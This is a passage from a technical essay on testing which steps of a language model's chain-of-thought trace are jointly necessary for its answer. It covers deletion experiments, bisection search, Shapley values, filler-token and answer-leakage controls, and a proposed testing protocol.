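By default, however, the regression adds nothing to single-step deletion. The full trace and one deletion per unit are just enough data to fit the equation exactly, so each contribution equals the drop in log-probability when that unit alone is missing. The constant is the full trace's log-probability minus these drops, and Wei and colleagues interpret it as the log-probability of the predicted unit with nothing before it. For the 17 × 24 trace, using probabilities instead of log-probabilities because the idealised reader's probabilities can be zero, all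 four contributions are 0 and the constant is 1, so the equation predicts that the reader would answer 408 with no trace.

More data can't fully fix this, because no sum of separate contributions can describe the trace. In any such sum, the losses from deleting {s1, s2} and {s3, s4} must add up to the same total as the losses from deleting {s1, s3} and {s2, s4}, since both totals include each step once. In the example, the first total is 0 and the second is 2.

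Wei and colleagues also test a version that doubles the number of deletions by adding randomly chosen pairs. If we fit the equation to the full 17 × 24 trace, its four single deletions and all six pairs, each step gets a contribution of 6/13, or about 0.46, so the method detects that the steps matter. But it predicts a probability of 0.38 for every pair, although deleting s1 and s2 is harmless and deleting s1 and s3 breaks the answer.

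AttriCoT was evaluated by removing the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of those before each target, and measuring how quickly the target's log-probability fell. It did better than the sentence-masking method of Bogdan and colleagues in almost every comparison. Adding pairs improved its results on GSM8K by less than 1%. This might mean that few of the sampled pairs interacted, or that the equation couldn't represent the interactions. With 60 units, even the larger version tests only 60 of the 1,770 possible pairs.

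Wei and colleagues list the limited expressiveness of linear equations as one weakness of their method and mention Boolean functions as an alternative. The Boolean function (s1 ∧ s2) ∨ (s3 ∧ s4) represents the two routes in the 17 × 24 trace exactly, but deleting any single step would still not reveal it.

Their scores also tend to be lower in longer traces. For a Llama model distilled from R1, the average contribution of one unit to another was 0.21 on GSM8K and 0.03 on expert-level science questions. This may be because longer traces contain more redundancy, or because most of their steps have little to do with one another.

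### Searching for redundancy sets

None of these methods identifies which steps are jointly necessary. Testing combinations directly would, but a 60-step trace has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. With five forced answers per combination, testing them requires 8,850 answers for the pairs and 171,100 for the triples.

For a monotone reader, deleting large groups and narrowing them down by bisection is far cheaper:

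1. Put the steps in any order and check that deleting all of them breaks the answer.
2. Find the shortest opening stretch of this list whose deletion breaks the answer, halving the range of possible lengths with each test. The last step of that stretch belongs to the breaking set.
3. Restore every step except those found so far. If the answer is still broken, the set is complete.
4. Otherwise, repeat the search with the steps found so far deleted throughout.

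In the 17 × 24 trace, deleting s1 and s2 leaves the answer intact, but deleting s3 as well breaks it, so s3 is the first member. The reader still answers 408 when only s3 is deleted, but deleting s1 too breaks the answer, so the search returns {s1, s3}. Each member is needed, because the answer was still intact when only the members already found and the steps before it in the list were deleted.

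With 60 steps, finding each member takes at most six tests. Including the checks, a pair takes at most 15 tests and a triple at most 22. The search returns only one set, but a trace with three five-step routes has 125 such sets. Repeating the search with the list in a different order can find others, but may not find them all.

Errors are a bigger problem than the number of tests. If each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, a search of 15 tests has only about a 20% chance of finishing without an error, and one early error can send it to the wrong part of the trace. The search can also go wrong without noise if the reader isn't monotone, since deleting a mistake may restore the answer. The experimenter should therefore retest the proposed set and all its smaller subsets with fresh samples.

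Once the search has found a pair, single-step deletion becomes useful again. In the example, deleting s3 removes the second route, so s1 and s2 each become necessary. In a 60-step trace, leaving out one known member and deleting the other 59 steps one at a time finds every pair that contains that member. This method directly applies Halpern and Pearl's idea of a contingency, but it misses larger redundancy sets.

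Another approach is to group steps before testing them. Macar and colleagues sort sentences by meaning in a separate study of how a model judges résumés, and an experimenter could delete each such group from a trace. This is a good way to find copies if the group includes all of them, but it will often miss alternative routes. A program might also group steps that are worded alike but aren't copies, such as "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 25 = 425". Deleting that group would still break the answer.

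Grouping steps by logical dependence suits routes better. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label which earlier sentences each sentence uses, and in the example such labels would connect s4 to s3. If such labels sorted 60 steps into 12 groups, there would be only 66 pairs of groups to test. But the labels come from reading the text, and the reasoning model may not use the steps as the text suggests. Removing a group that contains parts of two routes could also break the answer by itself, which would hide that there are two routes.

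With Shapley values, one can search for jointly necessary steps without choosing groups of steps in advance. Leo Gao proposed them for this purpose in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023), but warned that they have limitations. In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues apply them to mathematical expressions in a prompt's worked examples, using stratified sampling to reduce the computation.

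An experimenter usually samples only some of the orders in which the steps could be added. Adding 60 steps one at a time takes 60 tests per order, or 6,000 for 100 orders. If the reader is monotone and always gives the same answer to the same text, exactly one step in each order completes the answer, and bisection finds it in about six tests, or about 600 for all 100 orders. But 100 orders produce only 100 completions to divide among 60 steps. A step with a Shapley value of 1/60 has about a 19% chance of never completing the answer, which would make it look irrelevant.

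Even exact Shapley values don't show how the steps fit together:

| Trace | Delete one step | Keep one step only | Shapley value of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four necessary steps | breaks | fails | 1/4 |
| Four copies of a sufficient step | survives | survives | 1/4 |
| 17 × 24, two routes | survives | fails | 1/4 |

Together, the three measurements distinguish these traces from one another. They also distinguish a step in an alternative route from an irrelevant step, which has a Shapley value of 0.

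The sampled orders contain more information than the average. Suppose that in one order, adding s1 completes the answer while s3 is still missing. Deleting s1 and every step not yet added must then break the answer, but deleting only the steps not yet added does not. If the reader is monotone, any minimal breaking set among these steps includes s1, so bisection can search the steps not yet added for those that are jointly necessary with s1.

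## What deleting many steps does besides removing their content

Deleting steps from a long trace also leaves gaps in the text, shortens it, and may lead the model to solve the problem some other way. These side effects can break an answer that didn't depend on what the steps said, or preserve one that did. If a search finds that deleting both steps in the pair {s1, s3} breaks the answer but deleting either one alone doesn't, the cause may be a side effect rather than each step backing up the other.

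### Text the model would never write

A trace with half its sentences missing is unlike the text a model normally reads or writes. When Chowdhury and Manocha deleted half the steps at random, the answer changed more than half the time. Some of those deletions removed steps the model needed, and others may have left the text too disjointed for the model to use.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested how unusual rewritten traces are to a model. It used speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it token by token. The second model rejected the first token of all 335 rewritten traces, even when the drafter was the same model with a different prompt. The rewrites therefore started differently from what the model would have written, but this is little evidence about the rest of the text. Deletion keeps the model's own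 sentences, so anything unusual should mostly appear where a cut brings two sentences together.

For small sets, minimality removes much of the worry. If the experimenter restores s1, the answer returns even though the text still has a gap where s3 was. Minimality is a weaker safeguard when damage accumulates. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1, deleting any step lowers this by 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.8. Four deletions leave 0.80, which passes, and five leave 0.75, which fails. Every set of five steps is then a minimal breaking set, although no step matters more than any other. The size of the change helps distinguish these cases, because restoring one of the five steps raises the probability by only 0.05, while restoring s1 for the idealised reader raises it from 0 to 1. A gradual change is harder to interpret, because it can also occur when each step adds some evidence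 for the answer.

Deleting random sets of the same size gives a baseline. If a 60-step trace contains the four steps of the 17 × 24 example and 56 irrelevant ones, only 4 of its 1,770 pairs break the answer when deleted. If a third of random pairs broke it, general sensitivity to deletion would be a serious alternative explanation. The random sets should also match the proposed set in length and position, since removing two long steps from the end may do more damage than removing two short ones from the middle. *Bypassing the Rationale* uses a similar control inside the network, comparing the harm from replacing activations over the reasoning with the harm from matched control replacements.

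A high baseline can also occur without general damage. In the trace with three five-step routes, 27% of random triples break the answer, all because of the content they remove. It is more informative to find a cut at least as large that leaves the answer intact. In the 17 × 24 trace, deleting s1 and s2 removes as much as deleting s1 and s3, but only the second deletion breaks the answer. The small cores that Nikankin and colleagues found show that real models can also tolerate large cuts when the right steps remain.

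Those cores also had to meet a plausibility limit. It uses *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. If *P* is the perplexity of a text given the question, then

attainability = 1 − [*P*(kept steps) − *P*(full trace)] / [*P*(immediate right answer) − *P*(full trace)].

The score is 1 if the kept steps are as predictable as the full trace, and 0 if they are as surprising as the right answer with no reasoning before it. Nikankin and colleagues required a score of at least 0.8. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2 and the immediate answer has a perplexity of 12, the kept steps can have a perplexity of up to 4. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so one abrupt join in a long trace barely changes it. Nikankin and colleagues applied this limit to shortened traces that still preserved the answer. A claim that a deletion breaks the answer requires checking the broken text,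 which should be about as predictable as other texts of the same length that preserve the answer.

### Lost room to compute

Each token gives the network another position at which to compute and store intermediate results, so deleting a step removes some working space even if its words were useless.

Early tests suggested that the extra tokens themselves hardly mattered. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit. Later work, summarised by Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) in *Reading Between the Dots*, showed that small models could use such filler, but only with special training. More recent models can do so without it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% by inserting text such as "1 2 3" before an immediate answer.

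Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in two open models. They put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer, and didn't let the models reason in words.

| Task | DeepSeek V3: accuracy without → with filler | Kimi K2: accuracy without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
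| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In one experiment, researchers tested whether DeepSeek's answer depended on the filler positions by replacing its stored activations there with those from another problem. The other problem had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. Across 409 pairs of equation problems, the swap changed the answer 35% of the time, but produced the other problem's answer only 6% of the time. An empty remark such as "Let me do this carefully" could therefore belong to a breaking set because the answer depends on the activations at its positions.

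Length seems to matter much less when the model already has written reasoning to work from. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. On MATH-500, the longer trace changed accuracy by −0.5 percentage points for independently trained reasoning models and by +1.9 points for models distilled from R1. In another experiment, they padded concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning, which changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Traces with fuller reasoning were only slightly longer than the padded ones but beat them by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid say that padding recovers none of the benefit, though "little" would fit their numbers better. Still, lost length alone is unlikely to explain why an answer collapses when two sentences are deleted from a long trace.

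The usual control for lost length is to replace the deleted steps with neutral text of the same length, in the same places. If the answer is still wrong, lost length isn't the cause. If the answer is correct again, the length may have mattered, or the filler may have given the model extra tokens in which to solve the problem without the deleted steps.

Filler text that doesn't itself affect accuracy is hard to find. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours cut accuracy on four-digit multiplication from about 91% to nearly zero, as the model abandoned its short answer format and wrote long outputs. With Qwen3-235B, random numbers harmed performance when the prompt had no worked examples and improved it when the prompt had ten. In *Expanding Computation Spaces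 of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), inserted tokens raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12 points, but more than 64 copies of a special padding token severely lowered it for most models.

An experimenter should therefore use at least two kinds of filler and first test each by substituting it for steps known not to matter. Even a filler that passes this check may do more than add computing time. In one multiplication test by Baherwani and colleagues, the gain from filler remained when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem at those positions.

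### A surviving line that states the answer

Suppose the 17 × 24 trace ends with a fifth step, "So the answer is 408". A reader that can copy this line still answers 408 after all four calculations are deleted. The redundancy sets now have three members each, such as {s1, s3, s5}, so testing every pair of steps doesn't reveal them.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how much a line stating the answer can distort results. The main tests used worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with "The answer is" and a number. Garcia corrupted one third of the steps at a time by swapping arithmetic operations and adding one to numbers. Corrupting the last third lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered it by 4 points. Tests on the original solutions alone would have suggested that the model relied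 mainly on the last steps of the reasoning, when it was mostly reading the answer.

Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of right answers.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | right | 95% | 99% |
| right | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

The second row shows the danger for joint deletion. When the right answer was visible, corrupting the reasoning made almost no difference, even though Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of these problems from the question alone.

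Larger models are less easily misled by wrong answer lines. Qwen 2.5-7B followed 100% of them, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed 1%. Leakage can still affect larger models in a deletion experiment, because a model that rejects a wrong answer line when it conflicts with the reasoning can still copy a correct one after the reasoning is deleted.

After Garcia removed the answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 96% of the time with intact reasoning, and 94%, 90% and 92% of the time with the first, middle and last third corrupted, respectively. Each third looked nearly dispensable, yet the model almost always failed with no reasoning. Redundancy among the thirds would explain this, but it would also happen if the model corrected obvious arithmetic errors. Deleting one third at a time, and then two, would help separate these explanations.

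Removing answer-stating steps before the search prevents this kind of copying. Looking only for the phrase "The answer is" would miss some of them, because a final calculation can end in the same number. Of the rewritten traces that Wang and Reid examined, 60–80% contained the right answer, often because the rewriter had worked it out again. They responded by hiding every number, which would also erase the 340 and 68 that the idealised reader needs. A better method, used by Nikankin and colleagues, is to remove every step that is enough on its own to produce the answer.

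The text that replaces the line also needs checking. Garcia's first replacement was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With that ending, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

With these lines removed, the search no longer tests the original trace, but for a monotone reader, any redundancy set it finds is part of one in the original. Let *L* be the removed lines and *B* a redundancy set in what remains. Deleting *L* and *B* together breaks the full trace, and restoring any member of *B* repairs it. The full trace therefore has a redundancy set that contains all of *B* and possibly some of *L*. In the five-step example, if the search finds {s1, s3} with the answer line removed, then {s1, s3, s5} is a redundancy set in the original.

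### When the model changes its method

When some steps are missing, a model may work out the answer from the question, which hides joint dependence. The standard precaution is to keep only problems that the model fails without a trace. Nikankin and colleagues keep a problem if the model fails at least four of five attempts, but this rule would keep a problem that the model solves 30% of the time in 53% of cases. A rule that allowed at most two right answers in twenty attempts would keep it in less than 4% of cases. The control should also include filler of the same length as the trace, since DeepSeek V3 solved twice as many systems of equations when it had filler.

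A model may read the remaining steps differently because other steps have changed, which is harder to control for. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that testing a trace can alter the mechanism being tested. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers using traces with a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400, 30 and 5 in turn, giving 511, 541 and 546. The number 511 appears twice, as the result of the first sum and at the start of "511 + 30".

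They changed 511 to 611 in one or both places and recorded how often the model continued with the matching sum, 641. The figures are averages over 256 addition problems.

| Number changed | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9% |
| Second 511 | 21% |
| Both | 100% |

The final answer followed the same pattern. Altering only the last statement of the total never changed the answer, but altering the last two changed it 99% of the time. These are very clear cases of joint dependence, but the task was easy, and the experiments altered numbers instead of deleting steps. When only one copy is altered, the two copies conflict, and the model often seems to use the original numbers in the question instead. Deleting one copy creates no such conflict, so it might have a different effect.

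Kang, Musker and colleagues then changed only the second 511 and fixed the model's attention so that it drew on earlier positions as it had in unaltered traces for other problems. The next sum followed the change 73% of the time, up from 21%. With attention patterns from altered traces, the figure was 15%, so fixing the attention didn't by itself cause the rise. They conclude that the model responds to a changed number by relying on it less. This reduced reliance may also help explain why handwritten sentences had weak effects in the experiments by Macar and colleagues.

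This seriously weakens the common inference that a step did not contribute if changing it leaves the answer intact. The step may still have helped produce the answer in the unedited run, with another mechanism taking over only after the change. Single-step tests can therefore miss a step's role even when the trace contains no second copy of the step or another route to the answer.

The 73% figure isn't the step's true effect either, because fixing the attention is also an intervention. When Kang, Musker and colleagues fixed the attention for the step that copies the total into "So the sum is 546", the model followed the change less often than before, and they suspect that the procedure damages some mechanisms. They also chose a task that the model might be able to do without any steps. Models probably have fewer other ways to reach the answer on problems they can't solve without a reasoning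 trace.

Joint necessity is a more modest claim and withstands this objection better. It means that the model reading the trace fails when the whole set is missing and succeeds when any member is present. If the model changes its method after a deletion, that change is part of its response to the shortened trace. As with preemption, though, joint necessity can't establish which steps the model used in the unedited run.

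A model might abandon a usable set of remaining steps because the text looks broken, then fail when it tries another method. Restating one deleted step in new words helps test for this. If adding "20 seventeens make 340" restores the answer after s1 and s3 are deleted, and equally long filler doesn't, the missing information is the best explanation for the failure.

### A protocol for claiming joint necessity

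The following tests would support a claim that a particular set of steps is jointly necessary:

1. Fix the rule for splitting the trace, the answer prompt, the cut-off and the number of samples before testing.
2. Check that the model fails on this problem when it sees only the question, and again when it also sees filler as long as the trace.
3. Remove every step that states the answer or is enough to produce it alone, and check that the remaining trace still works.
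4. Using fresh samples, delete the whole proposed set and then each of its smaller subsets. Only the full deletion should break the answer, and restoring any member should raise the probability of the right answer sharply.
5. Delete random sets that match the proposed set in number of steps, length and position, and report how often they break the answer. Look too for an equally large cut that leaves it intact.
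6. Replace the set with two kinds of filler that have no effect when they replace irrelevant steps. The answer should stay broken.
7. Restate each member in turn while the others stay deleted. The answer should return each time.

For a pair of steps, with 50 random pairs as the baseline and 20 forced answers per test, this takes roughly 1,200 answers.
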